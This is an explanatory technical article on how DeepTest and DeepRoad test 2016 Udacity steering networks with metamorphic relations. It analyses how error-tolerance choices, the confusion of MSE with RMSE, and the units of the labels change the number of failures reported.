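# Steering-error tolerances in DeepTest and DeepRoad, and how they determine the number of reported failures

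## How can a steering model be tested when the correct angle is unknown?

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) and DeepRoad (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) are research tools for finding errors in neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Both take a recorded image of a road, add rain, fog or some other change, and run the network on the result. If the steering angle is wrong by more than a set tolerance, the tool counts a failure. The number of failures therefore depends on the tolerance as well as the network, and the two teams chose their tolerances in quite different ways.

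### What goes in and what comes out

A steering model is a neural network that predicts a steering angle from images taken by a forward-facing camera. It learns from recordings of human driving, without programmed rules for recognizing lane markings or taking bends. Each recorded image is paired with the human's steering angle at that moment, called the human label, and training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to these labels.

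Engineers call this design "end-to-end". *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the more usual arrangement, in which separate modules handle sensing, perception, planning and control, and each passes its results to the next. A tester can then check, for instance, whether the perception module found the pedestrian. A steering model has no such intermediate stage, so a tester can check only the angle it outputs. The models that DeepTest and DeepRoad examined do not control braking or acceleration.

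### A contest from 2016

Both teams took their models from a contest that the online education company Udacity ran in 2016 for its open-source self-driving car project. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) explain that contestants had to predict the human driver's steering angle from images with as little error as possible. The training images come from five drives of between 99 and 791 seconds, about 28 minutes in total, on two-lane roads and divided highways, with heavy shadows and some very tight turns. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) count 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images at 20 frames per second, which makes the test set less than five minutes long. The Udacity recordings that Zhang and colleagues used show only sunny weather,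 so testing how these models steer in rain requires rainy images from another source.

Published accounts disagree about what the labels measure. Tian and colleagues read them as the angle of the front wheels, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted that reading but noted that they could find no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else. Du and colleagues, who believed that the recordings came from NVIDIA, describe the labels as one divided by the turning radius in meters. The attribution to NVIDIA is probably a mistake, because Udacity's note on a companion dataset describes drives from its office to San Francisco along El Camino Real, the road it had picked for the contest's test set. Any conversion of contest scores into degrees depends on the 25-degree reading.

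### MSE and RMSE

The contest ranked its entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE). To get the MSE, subtract each prediction from its human label, square the differences and take their average over all n images:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (human label − prediction)²

RMSE = √MSE

Here is the calculation for four made-up images.

| Image | Human label | Prediction | Size of error | Squared error |
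|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1° | 1° | 1 |
| B | −2° | −3° | 1° | 1 |
| C | 5° | 8° | 3° | 9 |
| D | 12° | 7° | 5° | 25 |

The squared errors add up to 36, so the MSE is 36/4 = 9 square degrees and the RMSE is 3 degrees. The average of the four errors is lower, at 2.5 degrees, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Image D alone contributes 25 of the 36.

RMSE and MSE are easy to confuse, and confusing them can greatly distort the estimate of a model's error. On the contest's scale, where 25 degrees counts as 1, the same four errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20, so the RMSE is 0.12 and the MSE is 0.0144. Someone who mistook the 0.12 for an MSE would take its square root, get 0.35, and conclude that the model is typically off by almost 9 degrees instead of 3.

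### The models

Oinar and Kim (2022) report in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* that an entry called Komanda won the contest with an RMSE of 0.0512 on the private test data. Du and colleagues calculated that a program that predicted an angle of zero, or straight ahead, for every image would score 0.2076 on the test set, about four times the winner's error.

DeepTest tested the entries in second, third and sixth place because those three ran on Keras, the software library its prototype supported. Rambo, the runner-up, takes the differences between consecutive frames as input and merges the outputs of three convolutional networks (the standard type for images). Chauffeur, in third place, has one convolutional network that extracts features from each frame and another network, with a memory, that predicts the angle from the last 100 frames. Epoch, in sixth place, is a single convolutional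 network. Its trained version was not public, so DeepTest trained its own copy from the contestants' instructions.

DeepRoad also tested Chauffeur, along with two other models, Autumn and Rwightman. Autumn first computes how the scene moves from one frame to the next, then feeds the result to a convolutional network. Rwightman's inner workings are not public, but it could still be tested because altering the images and comparing the angles require no knowledge of the model's internals.

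A finished model's error score can vary between measurements. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092 for Chauffeur on the test set, compared with 0.058 on Udacity's leaderboard. They suspect that different versions of the software libraries explain the gap. A tolerance derived from a model's error can therefore vary too.

All of these models are contest entries from 2016, so the failure counts that the two tools produced for them don't show how often a current car goes wrong. DeepRoad describes its dataset as small and its models as simple, and predicts that a larger dataset and a more complicated model would cut the number of failures dramatically. Learned driving systems are now very different. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that takes in several cameras at once, generates a set of candidate paths and scores them to pick one. NVIDIA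 trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of driving, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), compared with 28 minutes for the 2016 contestants.

### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever supplies the correct output for a given input, such as a formula, a table, a trusted older program or a person. Often there is none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) takes this problem from earlier work by Elaine Weyuker and illustrates it with a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but checking that no shorter one exists would more or less require solving the problem again.

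Their way around this is to run the program a second time on a related input. If every link in the network works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. Suppose the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other. At least one answer is wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing the right one. A required relation of this kind between a program's outputs on related inputs is a metamorphic relation, and testing with such relations is metamorphic testing. Zhang and colleagues give a one-line example:

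sin(x) = sin(x + 2π)

A tester can check a sine program against this at any x without looking up a single sine.

A broken relation proves that there is an error somewhere, but a program that satisfies the relation may still be badly wrong. For example, a "sine" program that returns 0 for every input always passes the test above.

With steering models, the oracle goes missing at the moment someone alters the image. The unaltered recording (the seed image) has its human label. The altered version (the transformed image) has no label of its own, because nobody ever drove along that stretch of road in that rain. Nor can a tester write down a rule for the correct angle, since such a rule would, as Tian and colleagues point out, amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. But rain does not bend the road. If the model steers 4 degrees to one side on the dry image, it should steer roughly 4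 degrees to the same side on the wet one. In DeepRoad's notation, for every image i and every change of weather τ,

DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i)

where DNN(i) is the angle that the network predicts for image i.

This relation only holds for alterations that leave the correct angle unchanged. Rain, fog and a slight blur plausibly do. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees changes the correct angle, or at least makes it impossible to know without looking at the picture, so DeepTest excluded such cases from its count. DeepRoad has a subtler version of this problem, because the network that adds snow can accidentally remove a tree or a car from the scene, and removing a car might change the correct angle.

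A steering model that always predicts zero is like the useless sine program. It gives the same answer in rain, snow and sunshine, so it satisfies DeepRoad's equation, but it would drive off the road at the first bend. Consistency between images is separate from accuracy against the human driver, so it matters which one a given rule measures.

### How close is close enough?

Taken literally, the equation above is useless as a test, because steering angles are continuous and almost any change to the pixels will shift the prediction a little. Ul Haq and colleagues tried about the mildest change possible, converting color images to grayscale, and found that predictions moved by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, too little for a passenger to notice. A test that required exact equality would still record a failure for every image whose prediction changed at all.

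There is also no single correct angle. A car can safely drift a few centimeters within its lane, and human drivers do this constantly. In the Udacity test recording, the steering angle fluctuates slightly even on straight road, and Ul Haq and colleagues treat only angles above about 3 degrees as real curves. The relation therefore has to allow a range of angles, called the tolerance band, and the tester counts a violation only when the prediction for the transformed image falls outside it.

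Images A to D can illustrate how wide the band should be. Suppose rain shifts the model's predictions for them by 0.5, 2, 6 and 14 degrees. Suppose also that someone has studied the scenes and decided that the shifts on A and B are harmless, but those on C and D would take the car out of its lane.

- With a tolerance of 1 degree, the test reports B, C and D. The report on B is a false alarm.
- With a tolerance of 5 degrees, it reports C and D, which is exactly right.
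- With a tolerance of 10 degrees, it reports only D and misses the failure on C.

A wider band can only remove reports, so it may remove real failures along with false alarms. Tian and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of false positives and false negatives. In the example, 5 degrees is the right choice only because somebody had already sorted the harmless shifts from the dangerous ones, acting as the oracle that the test lacks. Real recordings are also unlikely to divide so neatly by the size of the shift. A shift of 3 degrees may be harmless on a wide, straight road and serious next to a guardrail, in which case no single tolerance classifies both images correctly.

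### The two tools

DeepTest alters seed images in nine ways, which include changing the brightness, rotating the image slightly, and adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters. It can also combine alterations, and it favors combinations that activate parts of the network that earlier images did not. Its tolerance is a multiple of the steering model's average squared error on unaltered images, so the tolerance is wider for a less accurate model.

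Zhang and colleagues developed DeepRoad because they thought DeepTest's fog and rain looked artificial, which left it unclear whether the model or the image had caused a failure. They trained an image-generating network on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to add those conditions to the sunny Udacity frames. DeepRoad's steering-error tolerance is a fixed number of degrees, the same for every model.

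## What does DeepTest's tolerance rule require?

A steering model passes DeepTest's rule on a transformed image if the squared difference between its prediction and the human label for the original image is at most a chosen multiple of the model's baseline error. DeepTest uses a separate threshold to select which transformations count.

### From an exact relation to a tolerance

The exact relation demands the same angle for a seed image and its transformed version. Tian and colleagues loosen it to allow for the errors that a model makes even on the original images. Their yardstick is the baseline error, MSE_orig, which is the model's MSE on those images. Every transformed image has to satisfy

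(human label − prediction on transformed image)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the multiplier. Raising λ widens the tolerance band.

DeepTest scales its tolerance by the model's error because an error of the usual size doesn't indicate that an alteration did any harm. If a model is typically off by 2 degrees on a dry road, an error of 2 degrees in the rain is normal, but an error of 10 degrees would be unusual.

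The inequality compares the squared error on a single image with a limit based on the average over a whole set. A model therefore has the same band width for every image, on straight roads and in tight bends, and a few large errors can widen the band for all of them. The four made-up images A to D from the previous section have an MSE of 9 square degrees. With λ = 5, the squared error may be at most 45, so a prediction may be off by up to 6.7 degrees. Without image D, the bend that the model handled worst, the MSE would be 3.7 and the largest permitted error 4.3 degrees. Including image D therefore widens the band for the other three images by more than half.

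### A worked example

The published baselines are 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch, on the contest's scale from −1 to 1. DeepTest labels them MSEs, and the example treats them that way, but they may be RMSEs. Tian and colleagues use λ = 5 for their model-by-model results.

Suppose the human label is 0.10. For Chauffeur, the largest squared error allowed is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. If Chauffeur predicts −0.40 on a transformed image, it is off by 0.50, so its squared error is 0.25 and the prediction passes. A prediction of −0.50 has a squared error of 0.60² = 0.36, which is a violation. Epoch's limit is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50, so the same prediction from Epoch passes.

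| Model | Baseline error | Largest squared error allowed | Tolerance band for a label of 0.10 | Prediction of −0.40 | Prediction of −0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.40 to 0.60 | passes, at the limit | violation |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.45 to 0.65 | passes | violation |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.61 to 0.81 | passes | passes |

All three bands extend well below zero. On these figures, a model can steer firmly to the left where the driver steered slightly to the right, and still pass. (Accounts differ on which sign means which direction. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats positive angles as right turns, while the results in the DeepTest paper treat them as left turns. The rule works the same way under either convention.)

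### Less accurate models get wider bands

Epoch has the largest baseline error of the three models and therefore the widest band. If one model's MSE is four times another's, its band is twice as wide. A perfect model would have a baseline error of zero, so any change in its prediction would be a violation.

The same network can get a different tolerance after different training. Epoch's published error was 0.08, but the copy that Tian and colleagues trained had an error of 0.10. With λ = 5, the limit is 0.40 for the published version and 0.50 for the copy. If the label is 0.10, a prediction of −0.55 has a squared error of 0.42, which would be a violation for the published version but not for the less accurate copy.

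Improving a model makes its error limit stricter if the tester recalculates the baseline. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on the original training data plus images with added fog and rain, its error on the original images fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Recalculating the baseline would lower the limit from 0.50 to 0.45. Any difference in the number of violations before and after retraining would then reflect changes in both the model and the tolerance. Tian and colleagues avoided this by comparing average errors instead.

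The scaling suits a test of whether fog makes a model much worse than usual, because each model's error is compared with its own usual error. It is a poor way to decide whether the steering is safe, because it allows less accurate models larger errors even though the lane is the same width. It also makes violation counts a poor basis for ranking models, because two models can make the same error on the same image and only the more accurate one gets a violation.

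### The comparison is with the human label

DeepTest's final rule compares one prediction with the human label, whereas the exact relation and DeepRoad both compare two predictions by the same model. In DeepTest's rule, the prediction on the seed image affects the result only through its small contribution to the baseline error.

The error on a transformed image can be split into two parts:

label − prediction on transformed image = (label − prediction on seed image) + (prediction on seed image − prediction on transformed image)

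The first part is the error that the model made before the alteration, and the second is the shift that the alteration caused. DeepTest limits only their sum. Take Chauffeur again, with a label of 0.10 and a limit of 0.30:

- Its prediction on the seed image is −0.40, and a slight blur moves it to −0.46. The squared error is now 0.31, which is a violation.
- Its prediction on the seed image is 0.50, and fog moves it to −0.40. The squared error is 0.25, so the image passes, although the prediction moved fifteen times as far as in the first case.

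An unaltered image can also break the rule. Among images A to D, with λ = 2, the limit is 18 square degrees, and the original image D has a squared error of 25. The share of original images that break the rule is always less than 1/λ, so with λ = 5 it is less than a fifth. To see why, suppose k of the n original images break the rule. Each has a squared error above λ × MSE_orig, so together they contribute more than k × λ × MSE_orig to the sum of all squared errors. That sum is n × MSE_orig, so k must be less than n/λ.

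Even a small share of seed images that the model already gets badly wrong could matter, because Tian and colleagues made 70 simple variants of each seed image, using seven transformations with ten settings each. One such image could therefore lead to dozens of violations that have little to do with the transformations.

DeepTest reports that the transformed images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their seed images. Part of this gap is inevitable, because the rule selects images with large errors. The seed images' low MSE suggests that the alterations caused much of the error, but we can't tell from an average how many seed images were already outside the band.

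DeepTest compares predictions with the human label, so it can catch the model that always predicts zero, at least in sharp bends, where the label is far from zero. But that model would break the rule just as badly on the dry image, so the violation would not show that rain affected its prediction.

The rule also needs labeled data. A tester with an unlabeled recording could check whether fog changes a model's predictions, but could not apply DeepTest's inequality. In the team's released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the script that makes Chauffeur's simple variants records the prediction for each one next to the seed image's human label, which provides the data needed for the comparison. The README lists a "metamorphictesting" folder, but the file listing has no such folder, and the scripts for generating images do not apply the inequality.

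DeepTest treats the seed image's label as the correct steering angle for the transformed image. The rule is metamorphic only in assuming that the transformation leaves the correct angle roughly unchanged.

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020), the team's follow-up, still compares each prediction with the original image's label and counts it as incorrect if the two differ by more than a threshold. The researchers added rain and fog to images from a driving simulator. For 45.8% of the images that the model had originally handled correctly, it was right on fewer than three quarters of the altered versions. Because the model had handled the original images correctly, its errors on the altered versions are easier to attribute to the alterations.

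### The baseline does not come from the training set

*DeepTest* defines the baseline for acceptable deviation using the "original images", meaning unaltered images. The note to its table of baselines names the recording HMB_3, which ARiSE-Lab's README lists as the "Test dataset". Epoch's training images came from a different dataset, CH2_002. The Morning Paper's 2018 blog summary of the research is therefore mistaken when it describes the acceptable deviation as based on error "versus labelled images in the training set".

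The released scripts for measuring the three models' accuracy also use two test recordings, HMB_3 and CH2_001 (the contest's final test data). They combine each model's results on both into one error figure, so it is unclear whether the published baselines cover one recording or both.

The difference matters because a neural network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones. For example, if a model has an MSE of 0.01 on its training images and 0.06 on test images, then with λ = 5 a baseline from the training set would limit the squared error to 0.05, while one from the test set would allow 0.30. A prediction that is off by 0.4 has a squared error of 0.16, so it would be a violation only under the training-set baseline. Anyone who followed the blog's description would probably get a narrower band than DeepTest's and report more violations.

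The choice of test images also affects the number of violations. Tian and colleagues say they chose their 1,000 seed images at random from the test set, but ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur uses 1,000 consecutive frames from HMB_3. Chauffeur predicts from the last 100 images, so consecutive frames make sense, and the script applies the same alteration to the frames leading up to each seed image. But these frames cover a single stretch of road. If that stretch is harder than the rest of the test data, the band will be too narrow for it, and the model will produce more violations even without an alteration.

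### Filtering out transformations

DeepTest's inequality makes sense only if the seed image's label is still roughly right for the transformed image, which is not the case after a large rotation. DeepTest's transformations included rotations of 3 to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 100 pixels and enlargements of up to six times, so Tian and colleagues needed a way to separate mild transformations from drastic ones.

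Their solution is a second threshold, the transformation filter ε (epsilon). A simple transformation counts only if

|MSE_(trans,param) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

Here MSE_(trans,param) is the model's mean squared error on all images with one transformation at one setting, such as a rotation of 6 degrees. DeepTest still measures this error against the labels of the seed images. If the error changes by more than ε, DeepTest drops that setting and every violation in it. Otherwise, it applies the first inequality to each image. The paper lists results for values of ε from 0.01 to 0.05 and uses 0.03 for its model-by-model results.

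The filter is a rough substitute for knowing whether the old label is still correct. The average error may increase because a large rotation has made the label wrong, or because the model cannot cope with a brighter image whose label is still correct. The filter treats both cases alike, so it excludes from the count a simple transformation that badly breaks the model.

The filter can exclude the settings that cause the most violations. Chauffeur's published average squared error is 0.06, so with ε = 0.03, a setting passes only if Chauffeur's average on it is at most 0.09. Each violation at λ = 5 has a squared error above 0.30, so violations must make up less than 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the images with that setting. They could approach that share only if the model were nearly perfect on all the other images. If the others kept their usual average of 0.06, the limit would be 12.5%. A brightness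 setting that caused violations on 500 of 1,000 images would therefore add nothing to Chauffeur's total, while one that caused violations on 100 images could add all 100.

This makes some of the published results hard to interpret. In the model-by-model results, 8 of the 21 combinations of a model and a simple transformation have a dash instead of a number. Tian and colleagues take the dashes for shear (slanting the image sideways) to mean that Chauffeur and Epoch made no such errors. But the dashes could also mean that the filter removed all ten shear settings because the models did so badly on them.

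Tian and colleagues do not apply the filter to rain or fog, because weather should not change the correct steering angle. This exemption makes a large difference for Epoch, whose error in the retraining experiment was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. The difference of 0.08 is larger than any ε in the paper, so the filter would have removed fog for Epoch, along with the 135 fog violations that DeepTest reported for that model. The same argument would justify exempting blurring and changes in brightness or contrast, since none of these moves the road. Tian and colleagues filter these transformations even though they list lighting and blur among the changes that should not affect steering much.

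The guided search combines alterations to activate more of the network. Its images are exempt from the filter because one image may have several alterations, and the filter cannot single out any of them. But the guided-search script for Chauffeur in ARiSE-Lab's code can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees, the same angle Tian and colleagues gave as their reason for needing a filter.

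## How wide is DeepTest's band in degrees?

At λ = 5, DeepTest probably allows Chauffeur to be off by roughly 8 degrees of steering-wheel movement, which turns the front wheels by only about half a degree. Taken at face value, the paper's figures allow up to 13.7 degrees, but the paper doesn't make clear whether its published baselines are MSEs or RMSEs, or what unit the angles are in.

### Four possible widths

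DeepTest's rule limits the squared error to λ × MSE_orig, so the largest permitted error in either direction is √(λ × MSE_orig), which is half the width of the band. Chauffeur's published baseline is 0.06. If that is an MSE, the half-width is √(0.06λ). If it is an RMSE, the MSE is 0.06² = 0.0036 and the half-width is 0.06√λ.

The result in degrees depends on the unit of the labels. DeepTest describes a scale on which 1 means 25 degrees. If the labels are in radians instead, 1 means about 57.3 degrees.

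| Reading of the 0.06 | λ | Half-width, in label units | If 1 means 25 degrees | If 1 means 1 radian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1 | 0.245 | 6.1° | 14° |
| MSE | 5 | 0.548 | 13.7° | 31° |
| MSE | 10 | 0.775 | 19.4° | 44° |
| RMSE | 1 | 0.060 | 1.5° | 3.4° |
| RMSE | 5 | 0.134 | 3.4° | 7.7° |
| RMSE | 10 | 0.190 | 4.7° | 10.9° |

Reading the baseline as an MSE makes Chauffeur's band about four times as wide at every λ. It also widens the bands of the other two models. At λ = 5 on the 25-degree scale, Rambo's half-width becomes 12.5 degrees instead of 2.8, and Epoch's becomes 17.7 degrees instead of 5.6.

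The worked example in the previous section used the wide bands. With a label of 0.10, Chauffeur's wide band runs from −0.45 to 0.65, while its narrow band runs from −0.03 to 0.23. A prediction of −0.40 passed for all three models, but it would be a violation for all of them with the narrow bands.

The wide band is so permissive that a program could pass most of the time without steering at all. Always predicting zero on the contest's test set gives an MSE of 0.043, the square of the 0.2076 RMSE from Du and colleagues. Chauffeur's wide band at λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.30, so at most 0.043/0.30, or 14%, of the test images could be violations, and the program would pass on at least 86%. The narrow band allows a squared error of only 0.018, which is less than the MSE, so the same calculation puts no limit on the number of violations.

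### The published baselines are probably RMSEs

A mislabeled variable in the code that ARiSE-Lab released could have led to an RMSE being reported as an MSE. The scripts that measure the accuracy of Chauffeur and Epoch both contain a function called calc_rmse, which returns the RMSE, but Chauffeur's script stores the result in a variable called "mse" and prints it with that label. Someone could have copied that number into a table of MSEs, though the code doesn't establish that anyone did.

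The contest scores are stronger evidence. For each model, Tian and colleagues list the MSE they measured and the MSE the contestants reported.

| Model | Contest rank | Reported "MSE" | Tian and colleagues' "MSE" | RMSE, if their figure really is an MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Chauffeur | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Epoch | 6 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Udacity ranked the entries by RMSE, and Chauffeur scored 0.058 on the leaderboard. That rounds to the 0.06 in the "reported" column, whereas Chauffeur's MSE would be 0.0034. The other reported figures also look like contest scores. Du and colleagues built two models after the contest and found that their RMSEs of 0.0709 and 0.1123 would have placed fourth and tenth. The second and third entries must therefore have scored below 0.0709, and the sixth between 0.0709 and 0.1123, which is consistent with their reported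 figures of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08.

The errors that Tian and colleagues measured themselves are close to the reported ones, so they are probably RMSEs too. If they were MSEs, all three models would do worse than always predicting zero, which gave Du and colleagues an error of 0.2076. That is hard to believe of entries that finished second, third and sixth.

This argument could fail because the published baselines may come from HMB_3 alone, whereas the 0.2076 comes from the contest's final test set. Errors could be larger on HMB_3 if it had much sharper bends. But to explain the baselines, Chauffeur's typical error on HMB_3 would have to be about four times its contest error, and its MSE there would have to match its contest RMSE by coincidence.

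Ul Haq and colleagues' measurement for Chauffeur also suggests that 0.06 is an RMSE, though it matches less closely. They measured an RMSE of 0.092, about one and a half times 0.06. If 0.06 were an MSE, the corresponding RMSE would be 0.245, more than two and a half times their measurement.

Chauffeur's trained weights and both test recordings are public, so running the released script on HMB_3 alone could settle this part of the question. If it prints a number near 0.06, the published baseline is an RMSE.

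### The code for the rule is missing

Even if the table contains RMSEs, the band could be wide, because Tian and colleagues may have mistakenly used the printed 0.06 as MSE_orig when they applied the rule. If they calculated the correct MSE and used that, the band is narrow.

The released code does not show which they did. A copy from June 2025 has separate folders of scripts for measuring the models' accuracy, making simple variants of images and running the guided search, plus a script that extracts images and labels from HMB_3. It lacks the "metamorphictesting" folder named in the README. A copy of the README under another account describes only the accuracy, image-generation and guided-search scripts.

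Epoch's guided-search script comes closest to the missing step. For each new image it keeps, it saves the model's predictions for that image and the seed image, along with the human label. Someone could apply the rule to that file with either baseline. The guided-search scripts for Chauffeur and Rambo save only how much of the network the images activated. Tian and colleagues report 755 guided-search violations for those two models, so they must have collected the predictions some other way.

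### Do the reported errors settle it?

DeepTest reports errors of 0.41 for the violations and 0.035 for their seed images, which can be used to check the band's width. Every violation has a squared error above the limit, so the average over all violations must be above it too. With Chauffeur's baseline and λ = 5, the limit is 0.30 for the wide band and 0.018 for the narrow one, both below 0.41.

If 0.41 and 0.035 really are MSEs, they fit the wide band well and the narrow band badly. Under the wide band, 0.41 is above the limit of 0.30, and the seed images' 0.035 is a little better than the model's usual 0.06. Under the narrow band, the seed images' error would be almost ten times the baseline of 0.0036 and about twice the limit, so some seed images must have broken the rule before being altered. That is possible, but it would undermine the comparison the two figures are meant to support.

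If 0.41 and 0.035 are mislabeled RMSEs, the MSEs are 0.168 and 0.0012, which fit the narrow band well. They do not fit the wide band at λ = 5, because every violation there has a squared error above 0.30, so the mean cannot be 0.168. The wide band would fit only for λ up to 2.8, and Tian and colleagues do not say which λ they used for the two figures.

The errors fit whether the figures are all MSEs or all RMSEs, so we can't tell from them which the paper reports.

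### A simple mix-up does not fit the counts

DeepTest reports too many violations for one explanation of the wide band to be right. Suppose Tian and colleagues treated the printed RMSEs as MSEs in both the rule and the transformation filter, which drops any setting that changes the average error by more than ε. With ε = 0.01, Chauffeur's RMSE on any setting that passed the filter would be at most 0.07. Its true MSE would be at most 0.0049, so its squared errors on 1,000 images would total at most 4.9.

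At λ = 1, each violation would contribute more than 0.06 to that total. One setting could therefore produce at most 81 violations, and all 70 settings could produce at most about 5,700. The same calculation gives limits of about 5,000 for Rambo and 8,500 for Epoch, which brings the overall limit to about 19,200.

DeepTest reports 15,666 violations at these thresholds. That is below 19,200, but many of the violations are far over the limit. At λ = 2, 4,066 are still violations, which means each has more than twice the squared error allowed at λ = 1, and 1,396 are still violations at λ = 3. Adding the published counts for every λ from 1 to 10 gives a lower bound on the total squared error. That bound equals the squared error of almost 21,800 violations that only just exceed the λ = 1 limit, which is more than the filter would have let through.

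This calculation assumes 1,000 seed images per model, the number Tian and colleagues give for making the simple variants. If they counted violations on a larger set, the contradiction could disappear. Otherwise, the band is wide only if the baselines are MSEs, which the contest scores are evidence against, or if the researchers used different quantities in the rule and the filter, so a narrow band is more likely.

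### The angles are probably in radians

DeepTest describes a 25-degree scale for the front wheels that runs from −1 to 1, but the released code suggests a different unit. The script that prepares HMB_3 copies the steering_wheel_angle field from the car's steering reports to the label file unchanged. Chauffeur's accuracy script divides the network's output by 16 before comparing it with the label, but does not divide anything by 25.

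Udacity stored its recordings in the format of the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software for robots. ROS's documentation for one version of the *SteeringReport* message gives the unit of steering_wheel_angle as radians. ROS gives the same unit in a related software package.

Neither of those packages is for the Lincoln MKZ, the car Udacity used. The index for the MKZ package, ROS's *dbw_mkz_msgs Msg/Srv Documentation* (2023), lists a SteeringReport message but no units. Closely related packages probably use the same unit for the same field, so radians are a reasonable inference. A hobbyist's project, *udacity SDC baseline*, also calls the labels "steering radians", but this is weak evidence because the hobbyist may have assumed the unit.

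Simple geometry supports radians too. For a program that always predicts zero, the error on each image is the size of the label, so the 0.2076 from Du and colleagues is also the root mean square of the labels in the test set. A car's turning radius is roughly the distance between its front and rear axles, about 2.85 meters for this car, divided by the tangent of the front-wheel angle. Each proposed unit then implies a typical bend:

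- **25-degree scale:** 0.2076 is 5.2 degrees at the front wheels, which gives a radius of about 31 meters. That is a very tight bend to be typical of almost five minutes of driving.
- **Radians at the steering wheel:** 0.2076 is 11.9 degrees. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels, so they turn about 0.8 degrees. The radius is about 200 meters, an ordinary bend in a road.
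- **One divided by the turning radius in meters:** this is the unit that Du and colleagues describe. It would give a radius of 4.8 meters, which is tighter than a car of this size can normally turn.

The 25-degree scale remains possible, because a root mean square gives extra weight to sharp turns. On that scale, every label lies between −1 and 1, so a single label outside that range would show that the paper's description is wrong. If the labels are instead steering-wheel angles in radians, turning the wheel a sixth of the way round is enough to exceed 1.

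The choice of unit also changes which part of the car the degrees refer to. If the labels are in radians, the wide band's half-width at λ = 5 is 31 degrees at the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels by only about 2 degrees. On the 25-degree scale, the half-width is 13.7 degrees at the front wheels. For the narrow band, the front wheels turn by about half a degree if the labels are in radians, compared with 3.4 degrees on the 25-degree scale.

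If MSE_orig is an MSE, the unit doesn't affect which images break the rule, because converting the labels and predictions to another unit multiplies the squared error and the limit by the same factor. If it were an RMSE instead, the squared error and the limit would change by different factors, and the number of violations would depend on the unit.

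## How far do DeepTest's counts move with the multiplier?

Raising the multiplier λ from 1 to 10 cuts DeepTest's total violations from 39,690 to 3,464. The tolerance band becomes only about three times as wide, because its width grows with the square root of λ. Violations from simple alterations such as blur almost disappear, while nearly a third of the fog violations remain.

### The images behind the counts

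Tian and colleagues applied seven simple transformations, at ten settings each, to 1,000 seed images. This produced 70,000 altered images per model, and so 210,000 predictions from the three models. The brightness settings added between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, and the contrast settings multiplied every pixel value by a factor of 1.2 to 3.0.

DeepTest also tested foggy images, rainy images and images from a guided search. The search started from 100 seed images and produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

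Only the guided-search counts can be turned into failure rates. For the simple transformations, the filter drops whole settings, and Tian and colleagues do not report how many settings were left, so the number of remaining images is unknown. They also do not report the number of foggy or rainy images, though there must have been more than 1,000 foggy ones, because Rambo alone had 4,112 fog violations at λ = 5.

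### From 39,690 violations to 3,464

The table gives the counts for all three models together, with the filter threshold ε at 0.03 for the simple transformations. The totals are sums of the four published counts.

| λ | Simple | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
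| 4 | 965 | 4,884 | 997 | 872 | 7,718 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 6 | 185 | 4,063 | 516 | 764 | 5,528 |
| 8 | 34 | 3,391 | 174 | 668 | 4,267 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The multiplier λ changes the mix of violations as well as the total. Simple transformations, such as blurring, brightening or tilting an image, account for 59% of the violations at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 5 and under 0.1% at λ = 10. Over the same settings, fog's share rises from 23% to 70% and then 81%. The choice of λ therefore affects whether the models appear to fail mostly on simple transformations or mostly in fog.

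How quickly a count falls as λ rises depends on how far its violations are over the limit. Of the fog violations at λ = 1, 31% have a squared error more than ten times the baseline, so they are still violations at λ = 10. Only about one in 7,800 of the simple violations has an error that large. The choice of λ therefore has a fairly small effect on the fog count but almost entirely determines the simple count.

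Raising λ from 4 to 5 widens each model's band by 12%. On the most likely reading of the labels, Chauffeur's largest permitted error rises from 6.9 to 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel. The wider bands remove about two thirds of the violations for the simple transformations, which fall from 965 to 330. The total falls by only 18% because most violations come from fog.

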